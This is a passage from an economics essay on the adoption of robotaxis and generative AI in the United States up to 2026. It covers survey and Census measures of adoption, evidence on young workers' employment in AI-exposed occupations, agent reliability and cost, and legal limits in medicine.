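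The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Cars with an excellent average safety record can still handle one rare situation badly, and Waymo had offered freeway trips to passengers in California only since November 2025. The DMV had to judge whether the cars could recognise a closed lane, and a low injury rate on city streets does not show that they can. When a human driver enters a construction zone, the police deal with one driver, but a fault in the software that Waymo's cars share can affect every one of them on similar roads. In December 2025 Waymo's cars had trouble during a widespread power cut in San Francisco, and city leaders later questioned the company about it, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

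A good record probably makes it easier to get permission for more driving of the same kind. The state approved eighteen counties only weeks after freeway service had begun to return from the first pause. But a company with a good record can still lose permission after a few visible failures, even harmless ones. Human drivers also have reasons to oppose expansion. In January 2026 Uber and Lyft drivers demonstrated outside the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, and asked it to take robotaxis off the streets, citing safety, as Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026) reported.

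Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. An 82 percent reduction leaves a little over one-sixth as many injury crashes, short of even a tenfold improvement. But losing permission for one type of road does less harm than losing it altogether. Waymo's weekly rides in California were about 9 percent below June's level in July and August, while its freeway service was paused or only partly restored, then reached a record in September.

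## Adoption of generative AI and its effect on jobs, 2022 to 2026

Generative AI, software that writes text and computer code or makes images on request, runs on computers and phones that people already own, whereas a robotaxi company needs a car for every few drivers it replaces. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the spring of 2026 about six in ten working-age Americans used generative AI. Its effect on jobs is much smaller than such wide use might lead people to expect, and is harder to measure than adoption.

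### Whether newer technologies spread faster

American firms adopted electricity much faster than computing. Wagener (2025), in *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, a report for a technology industry association, is therefore wrong about these firms in writing that each general-purpose technology "has been adopted faster than the prior one". Many people likewise see generative AI as the latest step in a steady acceleration.

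Comparisons between countries give better evidence of acceleration. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimated how long after a technology's invention each country adopted it, for 15 technologies and 166 countries over two centuries. Few countries recorded their first tractor or telephone, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the later growth in use. The average lag was 45 years, but it was more than a century for steam and motor ships and less than ten years for the internet.

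Part of this pattern arises because newer technologies have had less time to show long lags. The internet, for example, was too new for any country to have adopted it after 45 years. The lag also measures only the time until a technology arrives in a country, not how widely people there use it. Comin and Mestieri later found that poor countries had caught up in how soon technologies arrive but had fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. A chatbot on a website arrives in most countries almost at once, so its spread within each country matters more than its arrival date.

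A popular chart makes the acceleration look far greater. It shows how many years each technology took to reach 50 million users, such as 38 for radio, 13 for television and 4 for the internet. Newer versions end with ChatGPT. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 report by the US Department of Commerce, popularized the figures, which it took from the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

These adoption times are counted from different stages of each technology's development. The Commerce Department counted the internet's four years from its opening to the general public, but the PC's sixteen years from the first kit for hobbyists. Radio's 38 years must start before regular broadcasting began in the United States in 1920. The 1930 census found radios in about 12 million homes, so at roughly four people per home, nearly 50 million Americans could listen after ten years of broadcasting. The count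 for radio probably starts in the 1890s, when Guglielmo Marconi sent his first wireless telegraph signals. Counted the same way, the internet would start with the military research network of 1969 and would have taken nearly thirty years.

Counts of 50 million users are also hard to compare across eras, because 50 million people were about 40 percent of Americans in 1930 and are about 0.6 percent of the world's population today. Radio listeners also had to buy a set, while a ChatGPT account is free. In *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003), Gisle Hannemyr compared radio, television and the internet on a more equal basis and found that all three spread through the United States at similar rates.

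### People who use generative AI

A comparison is fairer when workers are asked the same question about each technology and time is counted from a similar event. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) took a 1984 government survey question about whether workers directly used a computer for their job and replaced the computer with generative AI. They surveyed about 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. Twenty-seven percent of workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 25 percent who used a computer in 1984. By 1984, the IBM PC, which they count as the first mass-market computer, had been on sale for three years. ChatGPT had been available for two years at the time of the 2024 survey.

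Generative AI's lead over earlier technologies is wider when home use is included. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which summarizes the August results, reports that 39 percent of working-age adults used generative AI after about two years. The internet took about five years to reach a similar level, counting from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and the PC took about twelve.

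The 1984 figure overstates how fast the PC spread. The question covered any computer, so it must have included clerks using mainframe terminals installed before the PC existed. Small computers had also been on sale for several years before IBM's. Correcting for either would make the PC's adoption look slower, which strengthens the finding that generative AI spread faster. However, the PC's first users had to buy expensive hardware, and the internet's first users needed a modem and a subscription, while ChatGPT's users could rely on equipment already in their homes and offices.

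The survey has continued every quarter. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, from the St. Louis Fed's economic database, shows the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI rising from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The 44.6 percent figure covers the same August 2024 survey that originally gave 39 percent. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* also uses the higher level, 45 percent, for late 2024. The revision is as large as seven or eight months of growth.

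Estimates from other surveys differ because the questions differ. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 65 percent of all adults had used an AI platform in the past week. That is more than the share of working-age adults who told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI at all, even though the SSRS survey includes retired people and covers only one week. SSRS asked about platforms by name, including Gemini and Meta AI, and some people probably use these without thinking of them as generative AI.

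Estimates of AI use at work also depend on the survey and on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a Gallup poll from February 2026 in which half of employees used AI at work at least occasionally, but only 28 percent used it daily or several times a week. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a comparison updated in November 2026, notes that surveys by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues find use at work still rising towards 50 percent, while a third, by Hartley and others, finds a decrease. Nearly 90 percent of users say they use generative AI every week, but only about a quarter use it every day.

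### Firms that use AI

The Census Bureau asks American businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 firms at a time. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). By late 2025, about 10 percent had.

In November 2025 the bureau changed its question to ask whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, gives both wordings). The new wording covers a factory's use of AI to write advertisements as well as to inspect its products. Measured use immediately rose to 17.3 percent, and by early October 2026 it had reached 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The change in wording therefore added about as much to measured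 use as the next eleven months of growth did.

The old wording had also misled people about the trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures in which AI use by firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14 to 12 percent. Some readers took this as a sign that companies were giving up on AI. Under the broader question, about 30 percent of firms that size used AI by February 2026 and 40.7 percent by early October.

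A second change came in October 2026, after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence". The bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that it was formerly called AI. The share of firms using it was 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0 percent in the second, which covered the two weeks to 1 November. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of firms were unsure whether they used it, more than before. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

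The Census figure is low partly because it gives a café the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but these firms had 32 percent of all employees. Some workers also use AI when their firm has not adopted it. Workers used AI for job tasks in 23 percent of firms, more than the share of firms that used it in a business function.

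Surveys of managers give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The consulting firm McKinsey put the figure at almost nine in ten in mid-2026, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36 percent of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

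Firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed reports a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared firms' expectations with their actual use six months later. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did.

### Payments and working hours

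Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, tracks the share of its customers that pay an AI company each month, which was 55.9 percent in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the share is highest in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and lowest in hotels and restaurants. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI as the AI company with the most paying customers on Ramp.

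Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms, and their share is more than double the Census figure. Payment records also miss free tools and AI features built into other software, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses. Technology companies' investment is even less useful as a measure of adoption, because they spend in expectation of future use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made $412 billion in capital investments in 2025, or about 1.31 percent of American GDP, according to TechInformed.

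The share of work hours in which people use generative AI is the closest measure to a capacity share. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used generative AI in 6.3 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Workers estimated that it saved them 2.2 percent of all work hours, up from 1.6 percent.

| What was counted in the United States | Share | Period | Reported by |
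|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 61.8% | April–June 2026 | FRED |
| Ramp customers that paid an AI company | 55.9% | September 2026 | Benaich |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% | April–June 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Firms that used AI in any business function | 25.0% | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| Work hours in which workers used generative AI | 6.3% | April–June 2026 | FRED Blog |
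| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% | April–June 2026 | FRED Blog |

The highest figure in the table is nearly thirty times the lowest, and someone could quote any of them as the adoption rate of AI. A worker who asks a chatbot to rewrite one email a week counts fully in the first row and hardly at all in the last.

The rows also imply different speeds of adoption. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, growth in the share of firms from November 2025 to early October 2026 gives a 10-90 lag of nearly nine years. Growth in the share of adults since 2024 gives eleven years, and growth in the share of work hours gives seventeen. The ceiling for hours is surely below 100 percent, but a ceiling of 50 percent shortens the lag only to sixteen years because the share is still small.

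These lags describe recent growth and are weak forecasts. The logistic curve for adults does not fit the early years. It puts 1 percent adoption in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, but a large share of adults took up generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and growth then slowed. The figure for hours counts the hours in which a person uses AI, so it probably misses most of the work that AI agents do unattended.

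### Use by task

Since August 2025, Bick, Blandin and colleagues have also shown workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to a government database, and asked which ones they do and which they do with generative AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), they call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20 percent of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent did in only one out of six. Use did not exceed 70 percent for any task.

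Two people doing the same task in the same job often differ in whether they use AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

AI companies use their own records to measure which tasks people use AI for. The best-known measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, began in February 2025 with a study by Handa and colleagues of millions of conversations with Claude. Software and writing made up nearly half of all use. In about 36 percent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the occupation's tasks. Claude helped a person with a task in 57 percent of conversations and did the task for them in the other 43 percent.

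Bick and colleagues compared their survey with the records of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The four sources differed in which tasks people use AI for, with a correlation below 0.4 between any two. The companies can see the conversation but usually not the user's job, so a lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper both look like people editing text. More than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats fall under editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers have jobs that list this as a task. The ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the company records, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

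The survey relies on people's memories and covers only the ten tasks on each list. But it includes people who do not use AI, and it can link tasks to occupations, which matters for studying jobs. Researchers have often used the tasks AI could do to estimate which occupations it is likely to affect. These estimates, called exposure scores, explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in actual use across occupations, depending on the score. Office clerks, for example, use AI much less than their scores predict.

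### What firms say about jobs

Few firms report that AI has changed the number of people they employ. According to Tabarrok, 2.6 percent of firms in a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2023–24 said AI had reduced their employment, and 2.8 percent said it had increased it. Two years later the figures were 2.0 and 2.3 percent, and the other 95.7 percent reported no change. These are probably percentages of the firms that used AI, because the 5.4 percent that reported a change in the first survey is slightly more than the roughly 5 percent of all firms that used AI at the time.

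*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report a fall in employment if they used AI in more functions or invested more in changing their operations for it. With those two factors held constant, firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were no more likely to report a fall. This is a correlation in a single survey, but it resembles the history of electric motors, where factory owners who only attached a motor to the old shafts changed little else.

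In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives likewise reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Over the next three years they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

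A firm asked whether AI has reduced its employment may overlook a gradual change. A manager who leaves two junior posts unfilled may not think of this as an effect of AI, particularly if business is slow.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely discussed evidence of displacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States, which according to Fortune serves roughly one in six American workers. It ranked occupations by exposure score and tracked employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's release. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had a 13 percent relative decline in employment, after the paper controlled for events that affected a whole firm, such as a lost contract. Older workers in the same occupations had no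 such decline. Software developers and customer service agents were among the clearest cases.

A later revision raised the estimate to 16 percent. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) then extended the records to June 2026 and used a simpler measure. It compared employment of exposed young workers with the level it would have reached had it grown as fast as employment of other young workers. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026.

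Nearly half of this 19 percent shortfall comes from employment growth in less exposed occupations. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19 percent. An 11 percent fall over three and a half years is still large, but it would be wrong to say that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs.

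Most of the adjustment came from hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. Hiring therefore fell before the number of experienced workers did, just as farmers bred fewer colts long before most working horses disappeared. The drop shows up sooner in a narrow age group, because about a quarter of people aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year. If employers took on 12 percent fewer 22-year-olds from late 2022, hired nobody at 23 to 25 and dismissed nobody, the group would shrink by 3 percent a year and be almost 11 percent smaller by June 2026. Unless employers later hire the people they passed over, the shortfall should gradually appear among workers in their late twenties.

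Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people use it more to help with their work. This supports the view that AI caused the declines, but the distinction between the two uses relies on records of AI conversations, which Bick and colleagues consider an inaccurate guide to occupations. A second finding is that young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on practice.

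### Other explanations for the decline

Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Fortune reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the fall in young workers' employment, while other critics pointed to overhiring, remote work and the pandemic's after-effects. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo, described a labour market in which firms do little hiring or firing. Such a market is hardest on first-time job seekers, with or without AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also argue that the decline in young workers' employment is not an early sign of displacement by AI.

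Some of these explanations fit the start of the decline better than its later course. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why young workers in exposed occupations did worse than others. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work. A correction of pandemic overhiring should have stopped at the pre-pandemic position, but exposed young workers were already roughly back there by November 2022 and then fell below it.

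Other checks weaken the result. The gap shrinks with controls for education, and some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was widely used. With controls for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the estimates point in the same direction but depend more on the choice of method. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive patterns and do not claim to measure AI's effect.

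*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the choice of data matters. It uses the Current Population Survey to compare employment among young workers in exposed jobs with employment among those in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. By this measure, employment among young workers in exposed jobs fell about 12 or 13 percent relative to the other groups, but their number hardly changed. In ADP's records, their number fell by 11 percent. In the earlier episodes that the paper examines, employment in exposed jobs fell for older workers too, so the difference between age groups is unusual.

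AI probably accounts for some of the gap, because the decline follows exposure and age together and has outlasted the rise in interest rates, but the evidence does not show how much. Even if AI caused all of it, it would have affected only a small group of workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide displacement.

### Danish workers

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in eleven occupations that AI should affect strongly, including marketing, IT support and teaching. The economists linked the answers to government records that follow the same people and workplaces over time, and compared how earnings and hours changed for workers who had adopted chatbots and those who had not.

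*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found no effect of AI chatbots on workers' earnings or hours. The first version, in 2025, ruled out effects larger than 1 percent, and a later version ruled out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The result was the same for heavy users, early adopters, workplaces that had invested substantially in AI, and early-career jobs. Adopters were more likely to change occupation and take on different tasks, but with no net change in hours or earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, report that most employers in the occupations studied had introduced chatbots and that workers felt more productive.

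The Danish records end in December 2024, so they miss the period when the American gap grew from 15 to 19 percent. This can be only part of the explanation, because the American gap was already large by mid-2025. Denmark may also differ from the United States. A St. Louis Fed analysis found that 43 percent of American workers used AI for their jobs in 2026, compared with an average of 32 percent in the European countries it surveyed.

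The two studies also make different comparisons. The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard compares adopters with non-adopters in exposed occupations, which better isolates the effect of using a chatbot but can miss effects that spread through a whole occupation. If every employer of marketing staff hired fewer graduates because it expected AI to do some of their work, adopters and non-adopters would both be affected, and the comparison would not show the change. The American study compares exposed occupations with others, so it would detect such a change, but it would also pick up anything else that affected those occupations.

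### Customer support, translation and freelance work

Studies of single occupations find effects more easily because researchers can observe the work directly. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at one company that gave them an AI assistant to suggest replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. The least experienced gained the most, and the most skilled barely gained. If the number of customer problems stayed the same, the company would need about 13 percent fewer hours of agents' time. The study did not follow the company's later hiring. It did find that newcomers became useful sooner, which could make a company more willing to hire them. The productivity gain therefore does not by itself explain the fall in employment of young agents.

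Translators faced machine competition years before ChatGPT. *Lost in Translation* (Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared areas of the United States with higher and lower use of Google Translate, and estimated that machine translation had prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Employment of translators kept growing for much of that time, so a count of translators alone would not have shown this effect.

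ChatGPT affected freelancers on online platforms within months of its release. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers on Upwork who offered writing and similar services then got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month, and their earnings fell about 5 percent, relative to freelancers in less affected fields. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months, advertisements on a large platform for work that AI could easily do, such as writing and coding, had fallen 21 percent relative to those for work that depended more on manual skills.

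The second estimate is larger partly because it measures new advertisements rather than the work of people already established on a platform. A fall in demand also reaches freelancers at the next job, because a client can stop buying articles without dismissing anyone or waiting for someone to retire. Most salaried workers are much better protected, so the same fall in demand could take years to reduce the number employed.

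## Which past bottlenecks apply to AI

About a quarter of American firms use AI, and workers use it in about 6 percent of their hours, although AI systems can do far more than that in tests. Earlier technologies had similar gaps between capability and use. Farmers waited for a tractor that could cultivate corn, factory owners waited for cheap power, and AT&T spent two or three years preparing each exchange for a cutover that took minutes. Some of these causes of delay are much weaker for AI, others are about as strong, and legal and security limits are stronger than they were for most earlier machines.

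### Scope and reliability

Corn farmers kept their horses largely because early tractors could do only some of the horses' jobs. The best-known measure of AI's scope is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same kind of work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

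The longest time horizons are uncertain because few of METR's test tasks are that long, and METR often had to estimate how long they would take a person. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even so, time horizons have grown by much more than the error since 2025. Tractors took about two decades after the Fordson to reach a settled design, and no comparable measure of their abilities rose this fast.

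A long time horizon does not mean that a model can do most jobs of that length. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task by what a new hire could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. Models did worse when success was a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

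Results from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. The table gives these rates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and the time horizons they imply if the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles.

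| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50 percent success | about 50 minutes | a little over 2 hours |
| Implied length at 80 percent success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents finished half the time more than doubled in seven months, but the length they finished 80 percent of the time hardly changed. The last row is a long extrapolation from tasks of two hours or more, but Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a similar result. He estimated that the best model of September 2026 would have finished 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time if it had followed the benchmark trend. That length is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

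Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Researchers sometimes assign impossible tasks, such as speeding up a program that is already as fast as possible. If 15 percent of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned over the year, so the figures may partly reflect different tasks rather than better agents. Still, a person who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a high success rate, and by that standard scope has widened much more slowly than the 27-hour figure suggests.

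*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test written by Google researchers, measures consistency more directly. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped in sets of four variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants of a question, their average was 85.8 percent.

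Most of this drop comes from small error rates compounding. If each answer has a 97 percent chance of being right, four answers in a row will all be right 89 percent of the time. The best models got at least one right answer in every family, so they did not fail completely on any of them. Repeating the work and comparing the answers would catch many such errors. It would help less with pictures, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers and gained much less from extra reasoning than text did. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so ordinary work should contain fewer traps.

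Limits on which tasks a technology can do already delay AI in software less than they delayed tractors in corn-growing regions. In office work the delay is roughly comparable, because models can attempt nearly every task but people must still check many of the results. Physical work depends on vision, where the models are weakest.

### The cost of a task

The cost of a tractor relative to horses and hired labour strongly affected when farmers bought one. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription costs about as much as an hour of an ordinary worker's time, so light use of AI is cheap by historical standards. Agents that work for hours can cost far more. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, its median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a working year. For the researcher at the 90th percentile, it would have cost $23,000 a day.

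These figures allow a rough estimate of the hourly price of agent time. If half the researchers used at least $2,400 a day and a tenth used at least $23,000, the average was at least $3,260. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. An hour of agent time therefore cost at least about $70, the hourly pay of someone earning about $146,000 a year. The comparison with wages is fair only if an agent does as much in an hour as a person does, and it may do much more or much less.

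The price of the agent is also only part of the cost, because somebody has to describe the task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person H hours at a cost of w dollars an hour. An agent costs c dollars, takes v hours of the person's time to instruct and check, and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The agent is worth using when

p > v/H + c/(H × w)

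If a task takes a person three hours at $100 an hour, and an agent costs $30 plus one hour of the person's time to check its work, the agent must succeed at least 43 percent of the time to break even. OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If the times and prices above applied to both jobs, an agent would on average save $107 per monitoring task and lose $55 per coding task.

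Even if the agent were free, the second job would not be worth giving to it, because the cost of checking alone requires a success rate of 33 percent. An automatic test that cut checking to fifteen minutes would make the job worthwhile by lowering the required rate to 18 percent. This is one reason AI has spread fastest in programming, where a computer can run the tests. When a person has to read and judge the work, checking can cost so much that even a large fall in the price of AI does not make it worth using.

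A partly finished task is often worth something, which the formula ignores, and a good enough agent will need less checking. But if cheaper models are usually less consistent, as seems likely, a firm that saves on the model will spend more on checking. In the Google study, the least consistent of twelve representative models was right every time on only 18.6 percent of the question families, though the twelve got at least one right answer in nearly every family.

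### Old equipment and new supply

Factory owners kept their steam engines because they had already paid for them. An office needs almost no new equipment to use AI, and a firm that rents a model can switch to a better one without scrapping anything. Tractor owners lost resale value when better models appeared, but a firm on a monthly subscription does not. It may still put off redesigning its procedures around a model that will soon be out of date.

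A technology that needs no new buildings or machinery may still be adopted slowly. Brooks gives the example of Linux, a free operating system that anyone could copy. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Some firms wait to see how new software works for others, and some do not want to change how they do business. An office's old equipment is mostly its existing software and records, which cost more to replace than the computers did in the days of the mainframe.

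AI still needs machines to do physical work. Like a robotaxi, a robot that picks fruit or cleans hotel rooms needs factories to build it and people to repair it. Old machinery and buildings will also slow some robots down, since a warehouse or workshop designed for people may need rebuilding before a robot can work there at full speed.

Factories in the 1890s could use electricity cheaply only near a suitable source of power. AI users, however, can share a data centre from anywhere with an internet connection, so a shortage affects all of them at once through higher prices or limits on use. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about double the 485 they used in 2025, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters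 of the increase. The agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth.

Doubling in five years means growing about 15 percent a year. AI computing can grow faster than that because new chips and software get more work from each unit of electricity, but the limit still matters for agents. If ten million workers used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, the bill at current prices would be $6 trillion a year. That is about a fifth of American GDP and almost fifteen times what the five largest technology investors spent on capital in 2025. Workers in ordinary jobs could use agents that heavily only if each task needed much less computing or the work were very valuable.

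Memory is the tightest of these supplies for consumers. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent. The shortage should delay chatbots very little, since most users already own a device. It could delay robots more, because they need memory chips too.

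### Reorganising the work

Companies were slow to move from mainframes to cheaper machines because they had to rewrite their programs and change people's jobs. AI users face much the same work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay examined in the Second Thoughts blog post *Lab vs. Life*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, partly because much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads and not in any document. METR's comparison of AI with a new hire points to the same problem. A bookkeeper knows which supplier always sends the invoice late, but someone has to tell an AI system.

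American manufacturers provide the best evidence on how reorganising for AI affects firms. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 on industrial uses of AI. Productivity and profits fell in the short run after firms adopted it. Older businesses lost the most, and about a third of the loss at older plants came from giving up structured ways of managing production. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, if they survived, so the productivity J-curve appears in individual firms.

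These results predate ChatGPT and concern factories, where a new system can disrupt a production line. An office worker can ask a chatbot to draft a letter without disrupting anything, but the study of Danish workers found that such use has little effect on hours or earnings.

OpenAI's researchers have changed their work much further. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of them had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. They still complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgment about research. Few employers have staff who can divide a problem among four agents and recognise a bad answer. Learning to do so will probably take most firms years, just as factories took years to learn to lay out machines that no longer depended on a shaft.

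### Law, liability and security

Motor trucks faced few legal obstacles because cities had already lost much of their power to ban particular vehicles, whereas robotaxis need a permit for each new kind of service. Medicine is an example of such limits in a licensed profession. Epic, which sells medical-records software, developed a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in the company's own validation, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and sent doctors many false alerts.

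Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have sepsis, adopts a tool that finds 20 of the cases and misses the other 40. The staff don't know which patients the tool missed, so they still have to watch all 1,000. The tool displaces none of the work it was supposed to do, and the staff must also investigate its false alerts.

Staff would still need to see a better tool work in their own hospital before they trusted it, because patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals. Doctors also remain responsible for what they sign. A hospital that let software decide alone would save doctors' time, but a lawsuit could cost it more than it saved. Regulators and insurers will want evidence from real patients before they accept this, and collecting that evidence takes time however fast the software improves.

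Exam results are a poor substitute for that evidence. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which suits a language model, and leaves out skills that are harder to test. Models have improved a great deal since then, but lawyers are still responsible for the contents of the documents they file.

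Licensing protects only part of a profession's work. Doctors don't need new permission to let AI write their notes or letters, and patients can ask a chatbot about their symptoms without seeing a doctor. So AI can spread quickly in medicine while the number of doctors stays the same. Professional bodies have more influence over the rules than AT&T's operators or New York's teamsters had, and are likely to defend the requirement for a human signature.

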